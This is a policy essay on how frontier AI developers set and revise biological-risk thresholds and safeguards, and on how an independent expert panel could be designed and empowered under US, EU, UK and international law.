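|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | **CB-1:** significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon with catastrophic potential. **CB-2:** replaces scarce top experts, so that a well-funded team could develop a new one | **CB-1:** ASL-3 protections or better. **CB-2:** protections at least as strong, covering more kinds of use | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
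| OpenAI | **High:** gives novices meaningful help to create known threats. **Critical:** enables experts to create highly dangerous new ones, or completes the work without people | **High:** no release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. **Critical:** safeguards during development too | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | **Critical Capability Level:** enough uplift to attackers to add expected harm on a severe scale. A lower alert threshold gives warning | A written argument that the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level | A corporate governance body |

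Anthropic uses the labels CB-1 and CB-2 when it assesses particular models. These correspond roughly to OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds. The lower threshold concerns beginners and known weapons, and the upper one concerns experts and new weapons.

All of these are vaguer than the tripwire that Karnofsky sketched, which specified $50,000, six months and a 10 percent chance of success. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical blog post, objects that OpenAI's High threshold could mean enabling 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. Internally, OpenAI treats a score of 80 percent on one test of hazardous biological knowledge as a sign of High capability, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). But the score is only indicative, and Anthropic admits that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will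 settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, so in practice people weigh the results and decide.

The companies have handled the baseline better. For CB-2, Anthropic compares a team that has the model with a team in a world where the best AI dates from 2023. OpenAI measures how much novices gain compared with using the tools available in 2021. Without a fixed year, each generation of models would become part of the "tools already available", and many small improvements could add up to a dangerous capability without any one model providing much uplift.

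### Acting without proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model had crossed the biological threshold. It had not established that the model had done so. In July OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks. It treated the agent as High and applied the matching safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

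*BioTIER*, a paper about which biological questions chatbots should refuse, reports that Google DeepMind also added precautionary safeguards when Gemini 3 Pro had reached the alert threshold but not the Critical Capability Level (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026). The company describes applying safeguards before its thresholds are reached as part of its standard approach (Google DeepMind, 2025).

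The evidence at the lower threshold has become somewhat firmer since. Marshall and colleagues write that Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.8 safeguards equivalent to ASL-3 on evidence that it could plausibly help people with basic training pursue known weapons, but judged it to be below CB-2. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, Anthropic likewise found that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. (A system card is the safety report that accompanies a model.)

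Applying a safeguard before anyone has confirmed the capability is called precautionary activation. The companies adopted it because they were unlikely to get proof in time. Nobody can test the dangerous task itself, and Marshall and colleagues describe trials of what people can do with AI help as expensive, slow and ethically constrained. By the time such a trial ends, the developer has usually released a stronger model.

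The costs of the two possible mistakes are also very unequal. Suppose a safeguard costs C and would prevent a loss of L if the model is dangerous. The safeguard is worth having when the probability of danger is above C/L. If it costs $100 million (an invented figure) and the loss would be $10 billion, the bottom of Karnofsky's range, the break-even probability is 1 percent. Waiting for proof means acting only when the probability is close to 100 percent. This calculation is crude, since no safeguard works perfectly and C has to include the cost of delayed research, which is hard to estimate. But waiting for proof would make sense only if C were enormous.

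Anthropic had already changed its policy along these lines in October 2024. The new policy required staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough below the threshold, rather than run a fixed list of tests and act if the model passed them. If staff couldn't make that case, the safeguards applied. A panel could word its conditions the same way, so that safeguards apply while the risk is uncertain instead of being delayed until it is resolved.

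In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its model Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. After gathering more evidence, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model did meet the Critical threshold. A precautionary rule would have triggered at the August announcement, whereas a rule that required proof would not have triggered until September.

The drawback is that such a condition, once met, tends to stay met. If nobody can rule out a capability in this year's model, they are unlikely to rule it out in next year's. Anthropic ran into this with its thresholds for AI that automates AI research. In February 2026 it wrote that the lower threshold, for a model that could fully automate entry-level research work, was becoming harder to rule out, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner,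 2026) reports that in November Anthropic told US financial regulators that, based on what it expected from future models, it had met a higher threshold, for automation that doubles the pace of AI progress. A day earlier it had judged that its newest released model had not met that threshold. Both statements can be true, but they show how far a judgement about a threshold can come to depend on forecasts instead of measurements. Restrictions triggered by a precautionary condition therefore need stated terms for lifting them even more than other restrictions do.

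### How the companies rewrote their rules

Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Many of the changes were technical, but version 3.0, released in February 2026, was a large one. The earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable, and to pause if those measures weren't ready. Version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

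Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. It also found that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid, and now prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue about the risk.

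In biology, the change mainly affects CB-2. At CB-1, Anthropic still plans to maintain or improve ASL-3 whatever its competitors do. At CB-2, it recommends that every developer reach a standard at which even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights or reliably get past the safeguards. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of uses, and work with policymakers on detecting threats. The old pledge covered roughly the difference between that recommendation and this promise.

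Anthropic still commits to delaying models when it has a clear lead or when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures. But both commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by the threshold for automating AI research, so a model could cross CB-2 without triggering either. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but this doesn't oblige it to pause.

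*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, defends the change by arguing that the old commitment was never as firm as people thought. Anthropic could always revise its policy, and it had warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This is a fair answer to the charge of a broken promise, but it is also a strong reason not to rely on Anthropic's next promise.

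Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, listed the new policy among the company's failings because it abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when Anthropic can't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded with a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety, including very aggressive filtering of biological content and the delay of a model called Mythos. The blogger thezvi, who recounts the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these were large sacrifices. They show that Anthropic will sometimes make sacrifices for safety, but Calvin was objecting that it is no longer committed to doing so.

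Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has since postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment, and that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. No published threshold required the pause, so a developer can act without a binding rule, at least when its leaders want to.

OpenAI made an exception for competition earlier, saying in its April 2025 update that it might "adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). According to ConductAtlas' summary, Google DeepMind says its security measures deliver their full benefit only if the industry adopts them broadly. All three companies therefore treat their competitors' actions as relevant to their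 own safeguards. That is sensible for each of them, and it is an argument for an outside body to set a common minimum.

### Relaxing a biological safeguard

There is no clear public case of a developer relaxing a biological safeguard because a new assessment found that the risk had fallen, though two episodes come fairly close.

The more recent one is GPT-Rosalind-6, which OpenAI released in October 2026 for biology and drug development. It has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model, but OpenAI lets it answer more questions. On a test of hazardous biological knowledge, it refused 9.4 percent of questions, compared with 29.2 percent for Astra, Infobae reports. OpenAI says the model still refuses to help make biological weapons.

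Only approved organisations can use the model. They must show a legitimate life-science mission and a credible use, restrict access to authorised staff, and have a qualified person review the output before it informs an experiment. OpenAI still rates the model High. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct, to allow for questions the model might be able to answer but refuses, the score was 85 percent, above the indicative threshold of 80. The model passed the High threshold on three of four evaluations scored this way.

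So OpenAI loosened the safeguard because it knew more about the users, not because it had found the model to be less dangerous. This is still useful for a panel, since it eases restrictions on researchers without anyone having to prove a model harmless. But existing users of the previous Rosalind model got a stricter one, since the previous model had refused only 1.8 percent of the same questions.

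The older episode concerns theft. On 14 May 2025, about a week before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The standard had already excluded insiders working for the most capable states. Anthropic argued that the biological danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a trick that defeated the filters than from theft by one of the few employees able to carry it out.

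The argument is reasonable, and Anthropic published it. But it is about which threats matter and rests on no new measurement, and the timing was awkward because Anthropic had a release waiting on the decision. An outside panel might have accepted the same change, but it would have had no release at stake.

### The company as its own judge

The main objection to these frameworks is that the company bound by the rule also measures the condition, decides whether the model has met it, and can rewrite the rule. The frameworks' own terms support this objection. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on risk and release. The company's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint four of the seven directors. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, finds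 that the latest version of Google's framework is an improvement but still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

Developers that assess themselves sometimes disclose their own lapses. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had not fully followed its own policy. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had left basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability out of some tests. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, explaining that rushing made the tests worse. That may well be true, but a regulated company can't normally double a deadline after missing it.

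The companies' record on biological risk is better than the objection implies. To protect their interests, they could have waited for proof of danger, which never came, and released their models with fewer restrictions, but they restricted the models without it. They may have done so because they take the danger seriously, or because these safeguards let them keep selling the models, which a pause would not. The pledge that Anthropic gave up was its pledge to pause. Both explanations could be true. A company would face a harder test if its model reached a biological threshold and the required safeguard was not ready by the planned release date. No company has publicly faced that choice.

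Outside evaluators help with measurement. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risk, ran one of the tests that OpenAI reported for Astra. OpenAI later corrected the score from 61.6 to 59.2 percent because Astra could search the web during the test and the comparison models could not. The correction was small, but such corrections require a record of the test conditions. METR, another outside evaluator, questioned the method behind an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low, according to thezvi.

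These evaluators can disagree with a company, but they can't stop a release, and they don't always have a right to review its work. Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, most recently its *Risk Report* of August 2026. It must get an outside review only if the report covers a model past the AI research threshold and leaves out so much that an outsider could not judge the conclusions. Crossing CB-1 or CB-2 does not make a review compulsory. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review and has had to approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic.

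The Trust's independence has limits. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and legal experts told NPR that commercial pressure could affect decisions such as whether to delay a risky model (*Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026). All seven co-founders and a majority of voting shareholders, acting together, could dissolve the Trust. That is a high bar, but Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School thinks founders and employees could ally to neutralise the Trust's control in a dispute over safety.

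OpenAI's internal arrangements are also hard to assess from outside. The *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI replied that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Outsiders could not easily tell whether the people who run the tests were still in place.

The limits of if-then commitments that Karnofsky acknowledged in 2024 have mostly appeared in practice. He warned about commercial pressure, and Anthropic dropped its pledge in anticipation of it, before any rival had forced the choice. He doubted that evaluators could ever entirely rule out a dangerous capability, and the companies gave the same doubt as their reason for acting in 2025. Anthropic's changelog also loosely fits his view that if-then commitments suit discrete catastrophes better than gradual risks. Since version 3.0, it lists no changes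 to the definition of CB-1, one to CB-2 and two to the threshold for AI research, which Anthropic says has been hard to put into practice.

The change to the definition of CB-2 in May 2026 illustrates the remaining problem. Anthropic said the new definition would better track the threat it was worried about, and the August risk report has a section on the change. The revision may have been an improvement, but "below CB-2" verdicts from before and after May refer to different thresholds, and the company that issued both verdicts also changed the definition. An outside body could have assessed a model against both definitions and published both results.

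Like Karnofsky, Amodei now calls for regulation. According to Mathur, Amodei wants government agencies or licensed third parties to run mandatory tests, evaluators to have access similar to that of employees, and regulators to be able to block a release, or even internal training, when the risk is unacceptable.

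## Setting up the panel: members, access to information and legal powers

An outside panel would take judgements about thresholds away from companies whose releases depend on the outcome. Whether the panel would judge any better depends on choices such as who picks the members, what they may read and how they vote. Governments have made the same choices for many other committees, and a new panel could learn from some of the results.

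### Choosing the members

The simplest arrangement is for a minister or agency head to appoint every member. That official has to act on the panel's advice, and choosing the members gives them some reason to trust it. They can also fill vacancies quickly. But they can dismiss members whose advice is unwelcome. In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the government on vaccines and appointed replacements. If a new government replaced the members of a panel on AI and biology in the same way, the panel's advice would change without any new evidence.

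Having scientific academies nominate the candidates and staggering the terms would limit a new government's control over the panel. If 18 members serve six years each, three seats open each year, and a new government needs more than three years to appoint a majority. This works only if the government can't dismiss members early. In 2025 the US Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of several independent commissions while their legal challenges continued, so fixed terms may protect members less in the United States than they appear to. Letting the legislature appoint some members would spread the power of appointment further, but seats might stay empty when the parties disagree.

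*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a board of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. Those fields are a sensible core for a board that classifies data, but a panel that adjusts safeguards on AI models also needs people who know how DNA suppliers check their orders, how far robots can replace skilled hands, and how to run a fair trial of what beginners can do. The panel should also include someone who knows how real attackers have behaved, usually an intelligence analyst, and at least one working virus or vaccine researcher, because much of the burden of a restriction falls on such researchers.

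A committee small enough to hold a discussion can't include all these people, but a core of perhaps 15 members could set up temporary groups for particular questions. If the mix of members is wrong, assessments will miss crucial points because nobody present knows to ask about them. This happened when the recombinant DNA committee voted on foot-and-mouth research without hearing of a nearby outbreak.

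Conflicts of interest are hard to manage because many of the people who understand the most capable models work for the companies that build them, used to work there, or own their shares. The EU's AI Act requires the experts on its scientific panel to be independent of any AI provider. This rule is clear, but it can leave a panel with nobody who has recently trained a large model, and the panel may then misread a test result. A reasonable compromise is to let company experts give evidence and answer questions, but not vote or draft the conclusions.

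Several of Bloomfield's co-authors disclose funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has long funded work on catastrophic risks, and others disclose consulting fees or shares in health and biotechnology firms. These disclosures don't discredit the paper, but they suggest that a panel's register of interests should cover grants as well as shares, since a member can have a financial stake in finding danger as well as in finding none.

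A register also needs a penalty for members who conceal a conflict. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes how diplomats disagreed about this in August 2026 while negotiating a science panel for the Biological Weapons Convention. They had long agreed that the experts should act as individuals, but could not agree on what should happen to one who concealed a conflict, or whether the country that nominated the expert should share the blame. Richard Guthrie, who wrote the account and has sat on such committees, thinks experts already take declarations seriously because they could lose future roles and funding if they made a false one. That is probably true of an academic who hopes for more committee work, but it is less convincing for someone about to join a developer at several times the salary.

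A stricter rule would cancel the member's vote and reopen any decision that the vote could have changed. But an overly strict rule would also be noticeable, because too few members would be left to vote on a decision about a leading developer after the others had to stand aside.

### Secret evidence and public reasons

A panel limited to public evidence sees mostly what developers have chosen to publish. In September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported that people had used its models in ways that bypassed biosecurity safeguards, including those meant to block users in certain regions. Anthropic described these people as working scientists and did not assert that they intended harm. Outsiders cannot check that description without the conversation logs, which contain users' private material and perhaps hazardous biological information.

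There are three obvious ways to handle classified material. The government could give every member a security clearance, which treats them equally but takes months and usually excludes foreign citizens, including some of the best experts. It could clear only a small subgroup, but the other members would then have to rely partly on the subgroup's judgment when they vote. Or agency staff could read the material and brief the panel, which is quick but lets the agency decide what the panel hears. The subgroup seems best, provided it has to write a conclusion everyone can read and state how confident it is. Trade secrets are easier to handle, since members can sign a confidentiality agreement and read the documents at the developer's office.

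Poor access would show in the wording of the panel's reports. A statement such as "We have seen no evidence of risk" means little if the panel was not allowed to look for any.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the UK government would not publish the membership of its Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). In May 2020 David King, a former chief scientific adviser, launched a rival group called Independent SAGE, and the government published the names of most SAGE members that month. People who cannot see who is giving advice, or why, may look for advice elsewhere. An AI developer facing two expert groups could quote whichever one it preferred.

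By default, the panel should publish its members' names and interests, the trigger conditions, and its conclusions and reasons. It should withhold any detail that would help an attacker, as well as test questions, because developers could train their models on them. Sometimes a trigger condition would itself help an attacker, since it may identify which dataset a weapon designer would want. The panel could then publish a general version with a cryptographic fingerprint of the full text. If anyone later suspects that the panel secretly changed its threshold, an auditor can check the original text against the fingerprint.

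### Votes, dissent and deadlines

Many committees try to work by consensus. Unanimous advice is hard for a government to ignore, and the effort to reach it can improve the reasoning. But requiring unanimity gives every member a veto. If 15 members each have an independent 5 percent chance of objecting to a proposal, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54 percent. Real members influence each other, so the true figure would differ, but a panel that needs unanimity will often reach no decision or a vague one.

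Majority voting avoids this, and it allows different rules for different steps. A third of the members might be enough to start a reassessment, because a review imposes little burden. A restriction would need a majority, because it burdens researchers much more. The panel should publish the vote count and the minority's reasons. Outsiders learned much more from the recombinant DNA committee's 17 to 3 vote in 1982 than they would have from a statement that "the committee agreed".

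The arguments for and against naming dissenters are more evenly balanced. Naming members makes them accountable and lets others check later whose judgement was best. But members who depend on a government or a company for their next job may keep quiet if they expect to be named. Publishing the reasons without the names loses some accountability but probably gets more honest dissent. Repeated unanimous reports on questions that experts elsewhere openly dispute would suggest that the panel chose the wrong rule.

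Researchers and developers need quick decisions, so the panel needs a deadline and a rule for what happens when it misses it. The body that reviews dangerous pathogen research under the July 2026 policy should answer within 90 days "where practicable", which allows late answers. If the panel misses its deadline for a chatbot that runs on the developer's own servers, the release could go ahead. A release of open weights should wait, because nobody can recall them. The panel could then block an open release by doing nothing, so the rules should allow it only one short extension. If it asks for the extension every time, either the deadline is unrealistic or the panel has too few staff.

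### The Pathogen Data Board

The Pathogen Data Board is the most detailed proposal for such a body in biology. It would govern newly created pathogen data, not AI models directly. Bloomfield and colleagues, who proposed it, argue that a model's abilities depend heavily on its training data, and that controlling the most dangerous data before anyone publishes it is easier than controlling every model afterwards.

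Congress would create the board as an independent body and have it write rules for classifying data. The rules would assign a level of control to each combination of pathogen family, characteristic measured and quantity of data collected. Before collecting data, the lead scientist would make a first classification, ideally with a simple tool that the board supplies. A committee at the scientist's institution or in the region would check the classification within a guaranteed time. The board would review the more worrying kinds of experiment, and scientists could appeal rulings to an independent body.

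Each of the proposal's four principles is a response to something that went wrong before:

- **Objective rules.** US policy on dual-use research asked scientists whether an experiment was "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, and people can answer that very differently. Ethics committees have also had to weigh the costs and benefits of studies far outside their expertise. The board's rules should leave little to local opinion, so that similar cases get similar treatment.
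- **A neutral arbiter.** NIH has often funded research and overseen its safety at the same time, then handed much of the oversight to the universities doing the work. Bloomfield and colleagues want a body that is neither hostile to scientists nor made up of their patrons.
- **Guaranteed timelines and appeals.** NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months. Scientists complain that some decisions look arbitrary, and appealing is difficult or impossible.
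- **Rules for everybody.** Many earlier policies applied only to people with government grants, although private laboratories also do significant pathogen research and build biological models.

The proposal also includes an if-then rule for relaxing a control. If a pathogen is causing a significant outbreak, policymakers should lift the restrictions on data about it, because rapid sharing is so beneficial then. Congress would fund a secure computing platform where approved scientists could work with sensitive data without taking copies away, so that small laboratories aren't shut out. User fees could help cover the platform's running costs.

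It is hard to make the rules as objective as the first principle demands. All but the lowest of the paper's five data levels depend on what data are "reasonably anticipated" to teach an AI system, the same phrase that Bloomfield and colleagues criticise in the older policies. They acknowledge that the levels are preliminary and still need precise definitions. But if the evidence for precise definitions doesn't exist yet, the board would have to choose between vague rules and exact rules that might be wrong. Exact rules are probably better at the start, as long as the board revises them often, because scientists can show that an exact rule is mistaken.

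Applying the rules to scientists who are not grantees could also be hard. A law that stopped privately funded scientists from publishing data would probably face a challenge under the US Constitution's protection of free speech, which is one reason to keep the restricted category small. The paper does not say who would appoint the board's members, how long they would serve or how many days a "guaranteed timeline" would allow. If Congress moves too slowly, Bloomfield and colleagues would have NIH write a first version of the rules, as it did for recombinant DNA. That would be faster, but there would be no neutral arbiter and the rules would apply only to grantees.

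### Committee, agency or regulator

In the United States, outside experts usually advise the government through committees governed by the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. The agency that sets one up must file a charter, balance the points of view represented, announce meetings in advance and normally hold them in public. It may close the parts that deal with classified or commercially confidential matters. A federal official approves the agenda and can adjourn the meeting. The committee can only advise, and it lapses after two years unless the government renews it.

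A big practical advantage of this form is that an agency can generally set up a committee without waiting for Congress. The recombinant DNA committee shows that it can also work well when the agency wants the advice. But a two-year life is short for a body that may have to watch for a condition for five or ten years. An official could also keep an awkward threshold off the agenda. The charter could address this by requiring that any condition that has been met go on the next agenda.

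A technical agency, such as CAISI in the US or the UK's AI Security Institute, has permanent staff who can test models every week and routinely handle secrets. But it answers to ministers, who can rename or reorganise it, as CAISI's recent history shows. An agency without legal powers also depends on developers' goodwill for access, and may hesitate to publish results that would put future access at risk.

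An independent regulator can demand evidence and order a remedy, but only after a legislature has created it and given it those powers. Writing its rules takes time, companies can challenge them in court, and its staff may come to share the industry's views.

| Body | Main strength | Main weakness | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal advisory committee | Outside experts, with public meetings and records | Cannot compel anyone to give evidence or act | The agency ignores its reports or lets the charter lapse |
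| Technical agency | Permanent staff who can test models and handle secrets | Depends on ministers and often on developers' consent | Testing shrinks after a change of government or a quarrel with a developer |
| Independent regulator | Can demand evidence and order changes | Needs a new law and slow rule-making | Rules describe models that nobody uses any more |
| Pathogen Data Board | Binding rules, with deadlines and appeals | No authority over models or existing data | Scientists divide up datasets to stay in a lower tier |

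These bodies can be combined. Experts could set the conditions and judge the results, an agency could run the tests, and a regulator could enforce the outcome. It matters most that the agency can test without the developer's permission and that the experts don't depend on an official who would prefer a different result.

### Why anyone would follow the advice

Funding conditions are often the quickest way to give a panel's advice some force, because an agency can usually attach them to grants without a new law. The July 2026 research policy uses such conditions, but grants give the government little influence over the leading AI developers.

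Contracts can bind some AI developers and data users. A government that buys AI services could require its suppliers to apply the panel's safeguards, and the owner of a sensitive dataset can make users sign an agreement before they get access. The government's November 2026 policy on DNA screening combines the two methods by requiring people with federal life-science funding to buy only from certified suppliers. A developer can still turn down a contract if complying would cost more than the contract is worth.

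A licence is a stronger power because the developer needs permission before it trains or releases certain models, and must show that its safeguards are good enough. Licensing suits irreversible decisions, such as releasing open weights. But it does the most damage when the panel is wrong, and it favours large companies that can afford the paperwork.

A statute can also give advice some weight without making it binding. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, can't order anyone to adopt its recommendations, but the law requires the transportation secretary to reply in writing within 90 days to any addressed to the department. A similar duty would suit an AI panel well. An agency or developer could reject the panel's advice, but it would have to give its reasons publicly by a fixed date. Rejecting a published warning might also expose a developer to liability,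 because it would find it hard to argue later that nobody could have foreseen the harm. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on biological threats, has a separate appendix on liability for the biological risks of AI models.

Voluntary pledges are the easiest to get, and they let people try out a procedure before it becomes law. But they are also the easiest to drop. Competition has already weakened the developers' own pledges, and a panel that relied on new ones would face the same problem.

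### The law in the US, the EU and the UK

At the end of 2026, the United States has no general federal law on AI or biosecurity. The Congressional Research Service explains that the only nationwide biosafety and biosecurity rules with enforceable penalties are those of the Federal Select Agent Program, which cover a list of pathogens and toxins. The July 2026 policy leaves out most purely computational research, so it would not normally stop an American company from training a model to design viruses. The new DNA screening policy places duties on suppliers and their customers, not on model developers.

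Senators have introduced several relevant bills:

- **S. 4069** would have NIST set standards to make certain biological datasets ready for use in AI models.
- **S. 3952** would have NIST develop standards and evaluation tools for AI, and includes provisions against its unintended use in developing biological and other threats.
- **S. 4363** concerns the next national biodefense assessment, which Congress could direct to examine the risks of engineering biology.

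As the Congressional Research Service describes the three bills, none would create a standing panel. S. 4069 could work against a data board, because well-organised data are more useful to everyone who trains a model, but common standards would also make data easier to classify. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will need a sponsor to reintroduce it.

Some states have gone further. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with biological weapons. They must follow the framework, but they choose its thresholds. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York has passed a similar law.

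Anthropic published a proposal for governments in June 2026. It covers four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research and development. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, developers of the most advanced models would test for catastrophic risks, reduce them, publish their findings and be accountable to a government agency. The other half of the proposal is about preparing society to withstand biological and cyber threats.

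This would fix one weakness of Anthropic's own policy, since an outside agency would hold the company to account. But the summary does not mention an expert panel or who would set the thresholds. If developers still chose them, the agency would mostly check whether a company had followed its own rules, much as California does.

The EU has the most developed law. Its AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act's preamble mentions lower barriers to developing weapons, including biological ones. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice from July 2025, which requires them to always assess four kinds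 of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 covers the same four, which suggests that the law is already shaping what companies write.

The Act set August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could begin to enforce these duties. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require the developer to withdraw it, and impose a fine of up to 3 percent of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, which can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU.

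This is the closest arrangement now in law to the panel and its cycle, because an expert body raises the alarm and an authority with real powers can respond. But the experts do not have to say in advance what would trigger an alert, and the Commission does not have to act on one. The Act also fits biological AI models poorly. Most of them use far less computing power than the threshold, many are too specialised to count as general-purpose, and the Act exempts models built solely for scientific research.

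The UK relies more on expertise than on legal powers. The AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, tests leading models for biological and chemical risks before and after release. It needs the developers' agreement to do this and has no power to demand access or stop a release. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but no such law has passed. British law does control dangerous pathogens and genetic modification in laboratories, so someone who used a model's design to make an organism could break the law even if the model's developer had not.

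### After the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the accord includes internal controls on models in areas such as biosecurity, a company team to check that the controls work, and outside evaluation. The accord is voluntary, and Trump described the approach as "self-policing". In June he had ordered another voluntary scheme, under which the government could examine advanced models before release.

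On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. At its first meeting, later that month, the group agreed to address biosecurity among other risks and to commission a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. According to the White House's account, relayed in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, the group will also develop ways for AI companies to warn the government of breaches and jailbreaks. The group did not discuss new laws.

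The warnings could be valuable because a panel can't respond to a trigger that nobody reports, and developers now mostly decide for themselves what to disclose. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the task force's charter raises the possibility of making such warnings a legal duty. The task force has 120 days to report, or until about 1 February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. Its report is also to cover the possible consequences of excessive regulation. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the plan lacked a durable strategy backed by authority from Congress.

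The government now has a route for warnings and has asked for scientific advice, but it has not said what finding would make it act. In October, Panjabi (2026) argued in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official* that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that AI biosecurity needs clear triggers for action before a crisis. The science advisers' report would be a natural place to propose some. But the council is a federal advisory committee, so the White House could accept, change or ignore its triggers.

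### An international panel

Pathogens, datasets and open model weights all cross borders. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that data controls will work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. The obvious forum is the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectorate or permanent scientific body.

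In December 2022 its members decided to develop a mechanism to review science and technology and advise them. They assigned its design to a working group that decides by consensus. Under the plan, a Review Group open to every member country would discuss developments, and a smaller Reporting Committee of experts would examine them in more depth. Temporary working groups could take on particular subjects.

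The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of about 150 scientific academies, tried out this design with the US National Academies in Trieste, Italy, on 27 and 28 February 2024. It chose AI and biosecurity as the subject. The partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* reports that 38 participants from 32 countries heard three briefings, split into two groups to discuss benefits and dangers, and approved a draft account of their discussions before leaving. An open online meeting in November 2023 had stood in for the larger body and helped narrow the questions, though both events were by invitation.

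The participants identified AI-assisted protein design as immediately relevant to the treaty and thought a temporary group of virologists, microbiologists, biochemists and AI specialists should study it further. They also wanted a continuous review of AI trends, perhaps as a standing item on the mechanism's agenda. The organisers judged the trial a success, and it did show that experts from every region can agree on a description of a difficult subject within two days. But the participants did not attempt any recommendations and had no government positions to defend, so the trial did not test the part of the job where a real panel would be most likely to get stuck.

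The real negotiations have progressed slowly. CBW Events reported that in February 2026 the countries agreed to fund the Reporting Committee's experts from members' compulsory contributions, while temporary groups could also take voluntary money. Compulsory funding protects the committee from a donor who would pay only for some subjects. In August the countries agreed that the Review Group should report every year, with a compilation for the treaty's five-yearly review conference. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists the science mechanism among the areas where the August session made measurable progress.

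By the end of August, negotiators had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 percent of the working group's whole report, but even formally agreed passages bind nobody until countries accept the entire text. The remaining disputes include whether the new bodies must work by consensus. Iran and Russia had raised most of the objections in recent sessions, but in August the United States alone opposed a compromise on how to balance the choice of experts.

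The working group had five working days left, in a final session that UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists for 7 to 11 December 2026. A review conference in 2027 would then have to approve the result. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he was still optimistic but that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

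### Can diplomacy keep up?

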